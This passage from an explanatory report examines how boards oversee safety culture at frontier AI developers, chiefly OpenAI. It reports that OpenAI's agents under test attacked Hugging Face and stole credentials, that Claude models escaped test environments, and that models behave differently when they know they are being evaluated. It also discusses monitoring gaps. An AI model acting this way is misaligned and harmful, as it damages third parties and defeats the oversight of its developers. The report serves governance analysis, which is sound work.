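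Before they acted, the directors could have asked a lawyer to interview other executives and compare Altman's statements with the documents, but they would probably have had trouble keeping that secret from him. In terms of the friendly-boards model, they were a strict board with few independent sources of information, which is the worst position for a board.

The law firm WilmerHale later examined the documents for a board with new members, reading more than 30,000 of them and conducting dozens of interviews. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the lawyers concluded that the directors had dismissed Altman because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, security, the pace of development or the company's finances. They found that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. They also found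 that the directors had acted without a full inquiry and had not given him a chance to answer. Bret Taylor, the new chair, cited these findings when he rejected Toner's account.

Toner's account and the summary conflict less than they seem to. A director can lose trust in a chief executive who wrongly told her that a safety review had taken place, without thinking that any product is dangerous. The summary explains why the directors acted, but not whether the information they received about safety processes was accurate. OpenAI has not published the lawyers' full findings, so outsiders have no published finding on that question to check against what Toner and her colleagues have said.

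Employees may have warned OpenAI's board about weak internal security before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years* relays a report by the broadcaster NDTV, in which five unnamed sources said that employees had raised the problem with both management and the board. The employees worried that too many people could see the company's code. OpenAI replied that it keeps its most sensitive work separately, under strict access controls. The report does not describe how the directors responded to the warning.

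### What former colleagues said under oath

In spring 2026 a jury in California heard a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, who accused the company of abandoning its charitable mission. Musk owns a rival AI company, and OpenAI argued that he sued mainly to damage a competitor. The witnesses' testimony about Altman is still useful, because they risked prosecution for lying and OpenAI's lawyers could challenge them.

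In recorded testimony, Murati said her concern was about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". She said he had sometimes been deceptive with her, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She also testified that he had wrongly told her a new model did not need to go before the safety board, according to AI Directory.

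If Murati is right about the safety board, one executive made the false statement to another, and directors might never have heard it. Watching Altman's manner in meetings would not have revealed it, but a director could have found it by checking each new model against the safety board's decisions, as the valve maker's director did with product launches.

Toner also gave a deposition. Courthouse News reported that former directors and an employee said they had raised concerns about safety processes as OpenAI became more commercial. According to Piedmont Exedra, three witnesses each suggested that the company was not properly fulfilling its mission. They included Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, and a director who had voted to dismiss Altman. Musk's lawyers had reason to choose witnesses who would make this criticism, and the directors among them were defending a decision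 that had cost them their board seats.

Altman testified on 12 May. He said "I believe so" when asked whether he was trustworthy. When asked whether he always told the truth, he said he was sure there had been times in his life when he had not, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). He agreed that he had heard business associates had called him a liar. A director learns almost nothing from these answers, because a dishonest person who had prepared could give the same ones as an honest person.

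### The departures of 2024

In May 2024 Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's superalignment team, resigned. The team worked on preventing long-term disaster from AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI disbanded it and said that others in the company would take over its work.

Leike then wrote publicly that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. He said that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and Brockman answered that OpenAI needed to keep improving its safety work to match the stakes of each new model, and that it was acceptable for this to delay releases. Axios reported both sides' statements in *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024).

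A board can check a complaint about computing power in an afternoon, though it can't settle an argument about whether safety has taken a back seat. When OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, it promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. The company must have records of how much computing power each team requested and received. If directors had seen those figures every quarter, they would have known of any shortfall before Jan Leike, the team's co-lead, resigned. It is not public whether they ever saw them.

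That month the news site Vox also reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Altman said that the company had never taken back anyone's earned shares, that he had not known about the threat and that he was embarrassed by it. OpenAI dropped the terms and released former employees from them.

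Such terms silence some of a board's frankest sources. If Altman did not know about the threat, he could not have told the directors. But anyone who had asked to see what the last three employees to leave had signed would have found it.

In June, seven former and four current OpenAI employees published an open letter asking AI companies to stop using such agreements and to give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, according to Techopedia's *OpenAI Defends its Safeguards and Safety Record*. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that debate was crucial. It pointed out that it had spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it. Eleven people are few compared with OpenAI's large workforce, and most of the current employees who signed stayed anonymous. They may not have felt safe signing their names, though careful people often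 stay anonymous even in companies that would not have punished them.

### A committee with power over releases

Later in May 2024, the board created a Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI announced that the committee would first spend 90 days evaluating the company's safety processes and then make recommendations to the full board. Altman, Taylor and two other directors sat on it, along with the chief scientist and the executives who led the work on alignment, preparedness, safety systems and security, according to IT Brew's *OpenAI’s new safety board is mostly OpenAI executives* (2024). The executives knew the work, but they were reviewing processes they ran themselves, so their review did not give the board independent assurance.

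OpenAI changed this in September, when *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the committee would become independent, chaired by Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were D'Angelo, former Sony general counsel Nicole Seligman, and retired general Paul Nakasone. Together with the full board, the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

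OpenAI also announced that company leadership would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. The committee would receive regular reports on technical assessments and on how models behaved after release, and would have "regular engagement" with representatives of the safety and security teams. This engagement is potentially the most valuable of the three, since it could give directors another way to get information that management hasn't filtered. Whether it does depends on who picks the representatives and whether an executive sits in, and OpenAI has not disclosed either.

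In October 2025 OpenAI reached an agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that let it become a more conventional business. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint the company's directors. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation's board and can require the company to reduce a risk, if necessary by halting a release. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

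Until its filing for 2023, OpenAI told the tax authorities that its mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity". A scholar of nonprofits, writing in The Conversation, noticed that the next filing omitted "safely", and thinks this will make it harder to hold the boards to account for safety. OpenAI still writes on its website that the mission requires advances in safety. Since published values predict little about how people work, the deletion is weak evidence about OpenAI's culture, but it may matter more in a legal argument about what directors must consider.

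The best evidence that the committee uses its powers is Kolter's own testimony in the Musk trial. He said the committee had twice formally requested a delay of a model, and that on many other occasions its requests for more data before a final review had led to a delay. He also said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of OpenAI's restructuring, quotes this from the trial transcript and calls it encouraging.

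A committee that has delayed releases is more credible than one that never has, but Kolter did not say how many releases the committee had reviewed. Two formal delays in ten reviews would suggest that it uses its power readily, while two in sixty might mean that the company fixes most faults beforehand or that the committee seldom finds any. The reasons for the delays are not public either. A director outside the committee could learn a lot by asking who first noticed each problem. If committee members did, they can find faults that their briefings leave out, but if managers reported the problems, the committee's record depends on those managers' candour.

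Not For Private Gain gives a less favourable account of the committee's resources. The committee's members are all part-time directors, and the campaigners found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. The 2025 agreement requires the company to supply the people and resources that the foundation reasonably needs, but the contract that sets these out is not public. The text that defines which "safety and security" decisions need the committee's approval is not public either. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the foundation was a grant-making organisation.

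In September 2026 Kolter was also the only foundation director the campaigners could identify who did not sit on the company's board. The others had to oversee decisions they had helped make. The agreement gave OpenAI until late October to have a second foundation director without a company board seat. Not For Private Gain wants stronger oversight and is suspicious of gaps in the record. The committee may have excellent staff work that has not been announced, but OpenAI could resolve that doubt by publishing a headcount.

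### What directors heard about the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves over a long period, stole internal credentials and copied private code. OpenAI calls the attack the most severe incident of its kind that it has found. The dates below come from Not For Private Gain, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and Mint's *After rogue AI hack, Hugging Face CEO asks OpenAI for ‘radical transparency’*, which draw mostly on OpenAI's report and on Reuters.

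| Date | What happened | Who at OpenAI is known to have known |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents behave in an unexpected way during testing | A team, which did not grasp the significance |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert | On-call staff, who decide the test need not stop |
| 4 July | Agents crash an internal server | Staff, who repair it and resume testing on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face | Apparently nobody |
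| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has been attacked | Nobody is known to have made the connection yet |
| About 20 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face | Those investigating the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in public | Everyone |

The Safety and Security Committee does not appear in this table. On 24 July an OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was reviewing the incident "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee". There is no public record of when the committee's members first heard about the attack, or whether they had heard about any of the earlier signs.

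The victim had announced the attack days earlier, but OpenAI's management did not know about it until about 20 July, so the board could not have learned of it from management before then. A board that tracks how bad news reaches it would have to record this news as coming from outside the company.

The earlier signs are a better test of internal reporting, because people inside OpenAI had seen them. The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the attack. Whoever was on call judged that the test could continue, which may have been reasonable given what they knew that night. But letting a hazardous test continue is like the refinery manager's decision to keep a unit running with two stuck valves. If nobody has to report such decisions upwards, directors see only the ones that turn out badly.

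The committee's briefings may also have focused on the wrong stage. OpenAI described them mainly in terms of releases, but these agents were dangerous before anyone proposed to release them. The committee's remit covers how the company develops models as well as how it releases them, but because the contract is secret, outsiders can't tell whether staff needed the committee's approval to resume testing on 7 July, four days before the attack.

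How OpenAI classified the problem may have affected who heard about it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says that the company first understood the attack mainly as a security issue, and later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies, meaning ones their developers did not intend, to solve hard tasks. A company may send a security fault to one team and a fault in a model's behaviour to another. A director can ask which team handles each kind of incident and whether anyone sees both.

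Some executives had apparently received a more direct warning. On 29 September the *New York Times* reported that two employees had emailed top executives months before the attack, worried that nobody was monitoring new models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go as fast as possible for the models to come out on time, and the employees said no new precautions followed. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the newspaper's summary. Gary Marcus is a longstanding critic of the company, and the employees were anonymous, but the reporters had seen the messages. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some of its monitoring was not running on the tests involved.

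The exchange resembles the one at Boeing's Renton factory, which never reached Boeing's directors, according to the shareholders who sued. It is not public whether OpenAI's directors knew of the two employees' emails. If they did not, an executive had decided they did not need to know. A director could have bypassed that decision by asking a question that required no inside knowledge, such as which tests of unreleased models were running without monitoring and who had agreed to that.

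Another incident that summer, on 18 June, involved access to Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme for older people. OpenAI learned of it in August and reported it to the government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. The company did not know about it for at least the first 44 days, so a faster reporting line to the board would have made no difference during that time. It then knew for between 10 and 40 days before telling the government, and checking what had happened would have taken some of that time. OpenAI has not said when the committee's members heard about the incident.

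After the attack, OpenAI let two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records of it, and published a technical report on 26 August. By then it had paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). These were expensive decisions, and a board that wants to know whether safety rules hold under pressure should give them weight. It matters a great deal whether management proposed the pause or the committee demanded it, but neither has said.

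OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company decides whether a model is safe enough. Not For Private Gain points out that the version in force in August dated from April 2025, although the framework promised a review at least once a year, and that it still described a company structure that no longer existed. Somebody may have reviewed it and decided to change nothing. But a director could see from the date that a review was due, and the minutes should show whether the committee asked about it.

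On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. He called the hack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that puts growth and speed before safety, and said it was one of 80 known incidents, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He alleges that the company ignored or missed warning signs while assuring the public that its tests were strictly controlled. OpenAI replied that he had singled it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found, and that it had been open about its investigation, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

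No court has tested Bonta's claims, and 80 incidents could reflect either poor control or a thorough search for problems, much as a busy hotline could. The case may still add to what is known about the board, because a court might one day order OpenAI to hand over the committee's papers. Outsiders learned what Boeing's directors had read only because shareholders sued.

### The dispute over the preparedness team

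The preparedness team assessed whether OpenAI's models could cause a catastrophe. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July, as part of streamlining before a share sale. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain.

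*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) compares the two accounts. Constantin had first published the newspaper's version without asking OpenAI for comment. The accounts agree on more than the denial suggests, since the *Financial Times* had also reported that senior people in existing teams were now responsible for the separate risks. They still differ on whether that arrangement counts as a team. Nobody appears to have lost a job, and the newspaper has not withdrawn its story.

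Whatever the company calls the reorganisation, directors need to know whether the work is still being done and whether somebody assesses the risks together, because a model may be tolerable on each risk but not overall. A director could ask for the last assessment from before July and the first from after it, and compare how many people worked on each, how long they had and who signed the conclusion. If three people now sign three parts and nobody signs the whole, the reorganisation has removed responsibility for the overall judgement. OpenAI has not said whether the committee approved the change or heard of it in advance.

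### Paul Christiano joins the committee

On 9 September Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board and the committee. While working at OpenAI, he had helped develop one of the main methods for training AI models. He left in 2021 and founded a research centre to study whether models might threaten the people who make them. If he does not join the company's board, he would also be the second independent director that the 2025 agreement requires.

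Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that neither the industry nor OpenAI was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and stressed that these were subjective beliefs, not the output of a model. He was joining the board because he thought OpenAI could reduce the risk considerably, and he was encouraged that other members of the committee took it seriously.

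Few boards appoint a director who has just said this about their company. Because he has done safety evaluations himself, he is much better placed than most to recognise a weak one and ask about a missing test. But he left OpenAI five years earlier, when it was much smaller, so his sense of how people there behave may be out of date. Experts can also miss problems by looking in the wrong place, as the engineers on the Deepwater Horizon did.

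Christiano wrote that his decision to join OpenAI was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of its safety practices, and that the world should judge all AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". This is sensible advice for outsiders, who can't see what he sees. By this standard, even his own later reassurances should count for little without evidence. The standard is harder to apply to the committee, because so little of its behaviour is visible. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reported the day after Christiano's appointment that Kolter had still not commented publicly on the summer's incidents, and that OpenAI had not answered questions about his position.

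### A letter from three dismissed employees

Around the end of September, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on safety. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on it. On 8 October the three published a letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other advisory bodies.

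Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside safety assessors, to preserve its ability to monitor its models, and to state clearly how employees may work with outside organisations. They denied leaking a story about new model designs to the press. They wrote that the company was still writing the rules for an investigation while it was under way, and that Korbak had followed those rules as they stood. They also wrote that Wang had accidentally opened a sensitive email because nobody had removed her access to an executive's inbox, and that she had reported it within minutes.

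Balesni also wrote in his own post that, in his last call with OpenAI, he was told the company no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property.

OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day, and Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes the reply at length. They wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. They said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising concerns, that the company forgives good-faith mistakes, and that it has never dismissed anyone for speaking up. They also said they were finalising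 contracts with outside assessors. OpenAI signed the first four in November, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, Wang said leaders were telling staff they strongly agreed with the letter.

Outsiders can't tell which account is accurate. OpenAI has not described the further breach of trust, and says it generally keeps employment matters private, which is normal and may protect the three. The three have an obvious interest in their own version. Both sides may be describing the same conduct, since one person could see long conversations with an outside safety organisation as diligence and another as carelessness with secrets.

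The letter says Balesni's work with other companies went on "in coordination and discussion with board members" and senior executives. The committee is in a much better position to check this, because the directors concerned know whether it is true. If it is, some of them had been hearing directly from a safety researcher whom the company then dismissed over a breach of trust. The committee would want to know whether anybody consulted those directors before the dismissal.

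Directors could also check whether the policies were clear. They can ask for the text of the rule each person broke and when it was written, then ask ten researchers separately what they may tell METR. The more the answers differ, the more they would support the letter over OpenAI. To see whether the company treated these three people unusually harshly, a director could compare the penalties for every breach of the same policies in the past two years, including breaches by people who had never criticised anything.

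Even a justified dismissal can frighten other employees. According to the letter, nearly 400 OpenAI employees had recently signed a petition about the pace of AI development, so many of them had felt free to disagree in public before October. The committee could check whether that has changed by counting the concerns safety staff raise in the following months and by interviewing some of them privately, without executives. Managers sent the reply of 9 October. No public answer from the committee has come to light, nor has any evidence of whether its members examined the dismissals themselves.

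## Where these methods fall short at frontier AI developers

Nearly all the evidence on how boards judge safety culture comes from industries that have faced the same dangers for decades. Frontier AI developers differ from these industries in ways that weaken each of the directors' usual methods, and in a few ways that help. Some of these differences are documented, but others are inferred from how the methods work elsewhere, because no published inquiry has yet examined an AI developer's board papers as the Australian panel examined Commonwealth Bank's.

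### Reports on tests the company sets itself

When a refinery's board reads that a relief valve passed its test, the standard for passing has usually been set by outside engineering bodies. A frontier AI developer mostly designs its own safety tests, runs them on its own models and decides which results are acceptable. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that this can make the developer the main assessor of technology it created.

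Outside reviewers have often depended on the company's evidence too. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and noted that it relied substantially on material the public can't see, such as Anthropic's own test suites and an internal survey of model use. Directors can ask for all of that material, but few could judge it without help.

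The technical facts also change between meetings. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that major models come out about every 110 days and that the computing power used for training grows fourfold to fivefold a year. At that rate, it grows by 40% to 50% between quarterly board meetings. The estimates date from 2024, so today's pace may differ, but a safety report can easily describe a model the company has already replaced.

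An AI model, unlike a relief valve, may behave differently when it is being tested. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier work with OpenAI showing that models' awareness of being evaluated affects their behavior. So honest managers could run a test properly, report the results accurately and still mislead the board.

These points are on record. They probably make an AI developer's board pack less reliable than a refinery's, though that is an inference. A director can partly compensate by asking which version of the model the staff tested, what has changed since, and who set the pass mark. A pass is very weak evidence if the team set the mark after seeing the result.

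### Indicators without an accident record

The worst outcome that AI developers worry about, losing control of a highly capable system, has never occurred. A board therefore can't count such events, and nobody can check which warning signs come before one. A clean record is also weak evidence of safety, since even 20 launches without a disaster don't rule out a high risk at the next.

Directors also lack a defined limit to compare the numbers they do get against. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the safety frameworks of 12 developers, which are published policies on how each company will find and control catastrophic risks. No developer had published scores for how likely or severe its risk scenarios were, and the paper rated all 12 below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept. A director can therefore see that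 an indicator has doubled but not whether it has crossed a limit.

Smaller incidents have become common enough to study. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had got out of supposedly sealed test environments and into outside organisations' real systems. A board could track how many tests ran without monitoring, how long staff took to respond to alerts, and how many dismissed alerts later proved correct.

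The lesson of Texas City probably applies here, although nobody has tested the analogy. A developer may get steadily better at stopping its product from giving customers dangerous advice, and report the improvement accurately. But that figure may be as poor a guide to whether the company can contain an unreleased model as BP's injury rate was to the condition of its pipes.

### Intuition without comparable cases

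A director who has run refineries has seen some go wrong, which gave her some of the feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary before trusting intuition. No director has seen a frontier AI developer cause a catastrophe, or watched one long enough to call it proven safe. The claim that this lack of feedback harms directors' judgement is an inference from other fields.

A director of a frontier AI developer also has no basis for estimating how common bad safety cultures are in the field, which has only about a dozen companies and no settled verdict on any of them. The earlier calculation about an uneasy director assumed one company in five, but a director here could not justify that figure over one in twenty or one in two.

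A director at a frontier AI developer does have one advantage, which is that she can check some of her predictions quickly. If she suspects that the tests on a new model missed something, she can write down what she expects to happen and compare it with what does happen once thousands of users have tried the model, within weeks of its release. She might collect three or four such results a year from one company. She would learn about faults that show up in ordinary use, but rather less about how well she judges rare ones.

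### Trust where founders hold the power

Some founders of AI companies are very hard for a board to remove. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes at Meta, so he can outvote all other shareholders if the directors turn against him. OpenAI's board dismissed a founder, but he returned five days later. Gomez and colleagues cite an earlier warning that internal auditors would struggle to stay independent in "fast-moving, founder-led organizations".

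Adams and Ferreira's model implies that a chief executive who knows the board can't overrule him has little to lose by being candid. Directors of such companies may therefore hear more from a founder in that position than from an ordinary executive, but they could do little about what they heard.

Staff at these companies often hold valuable shares, and the fear of being pushed out before receiving them probably discourages people from reporting problems more than the fear of lowering the share price. Suppose an engineer will receive $3 million in shares if she stays. If her warning delays a release and takes 0.1% off the company's value, she loses $3,000. If she thinks there is a 5% chance that a manager will push her out for it before the shares are hers, the expected cost is $150,000.

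These amounts are invented, and how much equity discourages people at AI developers from speaking up is an inference. But OpenAI once asked departing employees to sign terms under which they could lose shares they had already earned. A board could weaken the motive to stay quiet by guaranteeing that safety staff who leave after raising a concern will still receive their shares on schedule, whatever reason is given for the departure.

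### Visits where AI agents do much of the work

A director who tours a refinery meets the people who run it, but at an AI developer she increasingly meets people who supervise software. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In September it reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. These figures are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led the work.

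If they are roughly right, an engineer may honestly describe what she asked an agent to do without knowing how the agent did it. That is an inference, but OpenAI's staff apparently did not know in July 2026 that their own agents were attacking another company, so a director who had candid conversations with ten employees would not have learned about it.

The director can still use the visit to learn how people supervise agents. She might ask when somebody last stopped a group of agents and what happened to that person's deadline, much as she would ask a refinery crew about its stop-work cards.

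Agents also leave something that a night shift rarely does, a written record of what they did. She could ask for a few at random, but she would be unlikely to find a rare problem that way. Suppose that one record in 1,000 shows an agent getting round a restriction:

$$1 - 0.999^{20} \approx 0.02 \qquad 1 - 0.999^{3000} \approx 0.95$$

If a problem appears in about 1 in 1,000 records of AI agents' work, a director who reads 20 records has a 2% chance of seeing it, and she would need to read about 3,000 for a 95% chance. In practice the company has to use other software to read the records, so the director would instead ask how well that software works and which agents it covers.

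### Where AI developers are easier to see into

Directors of AI companies are arguably better placed to judge safety culture than those of Boeing or BP, because their companies are small for their importance. Anthropic had about 1,300 employees in 2025, according to Gomez and colleagues. If two levels of management stand between an engineer and the board, and each passes on 80% of concerns, 64% reach the board, compared with 41% through four levels. But Anthropic had reached that size by doubling, so many of its employees were new to whatever habits it had.

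Employees at frontier AI developers also speak up more than most. Leading researchers have resigned and publicly explained why, and hundreds of OpenAI employees signed the petition on the pace of AI development. Directors who read the news would have learned of serious complaints without asking anybody. But they would have heard mainly from people who were leaving or angry enough to risk their jobs, and the dismissals of October 2026 may have made others more careful about speaking up.

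Developers also publish long safety reports, which outsiders criticise in detail. A director at Anthropic can read METR's objections to a risk report before the board discusses the report. Most refinery directors probably don't have outside criticism like this to read.

These advantages help most with trust and visits, where the board's problem is getting people to talk. They do almost nothing to make up for the missing accident record, because even frank, well-informed employees have never seen the worst case. This is a good reason to build checks that rely less on people's impressions, and companies and governments have started building several.

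### Anthropic's trust and the reports its board receives

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees who own no stock in the company and elect some of its directors. When Anthropic described the trust in 2023, it planned for the trustees to eventually elect a majority of the board. The directors they choose don't owe their seats to the chief executive or to investors, so they can take positions that both dislike.

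Anthropic's trust affects a director's loyalties more than her knowledge. Trustees see less of the company's daily work than directors do, and they depend on people inside it for information. Anthropic also says that a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent, so the trust's independence depends on shareholders not using that power.

The company's safety framework, which it calls its scaling policy, does give the board information. Under the May 2025 version, as Stelling and colleagues describe it, staff sent reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who then shared their decisions with the board and the trust. Employees could also report breaches anonymously to that officer, and complaints about the officer could go to directors.

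Under that procedure, directors could see that a review had taken place and what the two executives had concluded. They would learn about disagreement among staff below the executives only if somebody had written it into a report. Anthropic replaced this version in February 2026 and now has outsiders review its risk reports, which gives directors an account that wasn't written by the executives who made the decision. For the February report, however, METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave out the non-public evidence.

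### What the safety frameworks promise about oversight

Stelling and colleagues scored each framework on 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0% means the company did not mention the practice, 50% means partial coverage with important gaps, and 100% means an exemplary commitment. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing them. Within each group, the researchers gave more weight to the criteria they thought more important.

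Anthropic scored highest overall with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and the median was 18%. On governance, which covers oversight and culture, Anthropic scored 49%, OpenAI 35% and Google DeepMind 12%, with a median of 20%. A company that copied the best governance practice of every competitor would have scored 75%, so most of the missing commitments already exist somewhere in the industry.

| Practice | Highest score | The other end of the range |
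|---|---|---|
| A management committee for risk | G42, 90% | Median of 0% |
| An executive risk officer | Anthropic, 75% | 8 of 12 companies at 0% |
| Internal audit of AI risk | Microsoft, 50% | 7 of 12 at 0% |
| People whose job is to challenge decisions | OpenAI, G42 and NVIDIA, 50% | 7 of 12 at 10% or below |
| Risk culture | NVIDIA, 75% | 8 of 12 at 10% or below |
| A promise not to interfere with outsiders' findings | None above 0% | All 12 at 0% |

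SaferAI, which did the scoring, discloses that it had helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi that came third. Large listed companies normally have internal auditors, so a zero for internal audit may mean only that the company has not promised to have them examine AI risk.

The more serious limit for directors is that the scores measure what companies say they do. xAI scored 50% for risk culture, one of the better results, but Stelling and colleagues also record that it released its Grok 4 model without the document of test results it had promised in its framework. The scores are useful to directors mainly as a list of questions. A director whose company scored 0% for internal audit can ask for the name of whoever does that work instead.

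### Internal auditors for AI risk

Gomez and colleagues divide what internal auditors at a frontier developer could examine into three levels. At the model level, auditors check whether the safety tests reflect how the model really behaves. At the system level, they check whether monitoring, access controls and incident response work in practice. At the governance level, they check who may approve a release, who can overrule the approver, and whether the board hears about it.

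Checks on the model give the most direct evidence, but they need scarce specialists and go out of date fastest. Governance checks are cheap and last longer, but they can give a badly wrong picture of the technology. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, the American credit agency, which had risk registers and incident policies but failed to fix a known weakness before its 2017 data breach.

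A board can probably learn the most about culture for its effort at the system level. An auditor can take the last ten alerts and find out who saw each one and what they did. This takes ordinary audit skill and very little knowledge of machine learning, and it shows how people behave when stopping would delay their work.

High-risk subjects are usually audited once a year, so at the pace the paper cites, about three major releases could come out between audits. Gomez and colleagues suggest adding quick reviews of six to eight weeks when something unexpected happens. They favour an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists, because the head can keep the most sensitive material inside the company. They also warn against auditors checking controls they recently helped design, which is a real danger where few people understand the work.

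Their paper sets out options but reports no results from a developer that has tried them. Nobody yet knows how often internal auditors would have caught the problems of 2026.

### Duties in Europe, California and Illinois

Developers can voluntarily follow the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its eighth commitment, as Gomez and colleagues summarise it, a company must decide who is responsible for checking whether it handles the largest risks adequately, and report the results to its board or an equivalent body. The company may choose employees or outsiders for this role.

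The same commitment covers risk culture. Signs of a healthy risk culture include anonymous surveys in which staff say they feel comfortable raising concerns, and reporting channels that people actually use. These measures are sensible, but they have the same weaknesses as climate surveys and hotline counts elsewhere. A board would still want to know who chose the survey and what happened to the people who used the channel.

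California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to let employees who work on catastrophic risk report dangers anonymously. The company must share those reports and its responses with officers and directors at least every quarter, except that a report accusing one of them doesn't go to that person. The law also forbids retaliation against these employees. Boeing's directors had no such channel in 2018, when a senior manager at the 737 factory took his warning to the head of the 737 programme.

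The protection covers only people whose job is to assess or manage these risks, so an ordinary engineer who notices a problem may fall outside it. Management also runs the channel and writes the responses. Directors who receive four empty quarterly reports in a row should treat them as they would a hotline that gets no calls, and ask safety staff whether they know the channel exists.

SB 53 also allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer breaks its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. The fines may encourage companies to promise only to "consider" pausing training at a stated threshold, since that promise is much harder to break than a promise to pause. Boards that approve a framework should look for such wording, because lawyers have a good reason to suggest it.

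Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. Until then, the requirement's only benefit to a board there is time to find an auditor who understands the subject.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page agreement with President Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promises to control and monitor its models, to have an internal team check the controls, to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and to have a board committee oversee all of this.

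The accord's fourth layer most directly affects what directors know. It says each company will "designate an independent committee of the board of directors", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The committee is to receive reports from the teams that run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and to make sure that the company fixes the problems they find. If companies follow this literally, directors will get several accounts of the same controls, at least one of them from people who don't work for the chief executive.

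*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the agreement creates no new legal requirements. According to Business Standard, it names no common auditor or testing method. The agreement is one page long, which leaves little room to define "independent". OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee already existed when the company signed, so OpenAI could point to it without changing anything.

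A committee that receives regular reports would also help directors defend themselves in court under Delaware law, because the duty of oversight depends mainly on whether they tried to oversee the company. A board could satisfy the accord and protect its members while learning little about the company's safety culture.

More rules may follow. The signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the president has also set up a federal task force that must report within 120 days. Its report is therefore due by about the start of February 2027. As of early December, there was no known public account of which committee each signatory had designated or what that committee had received.

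### Outside evaluators inside the company

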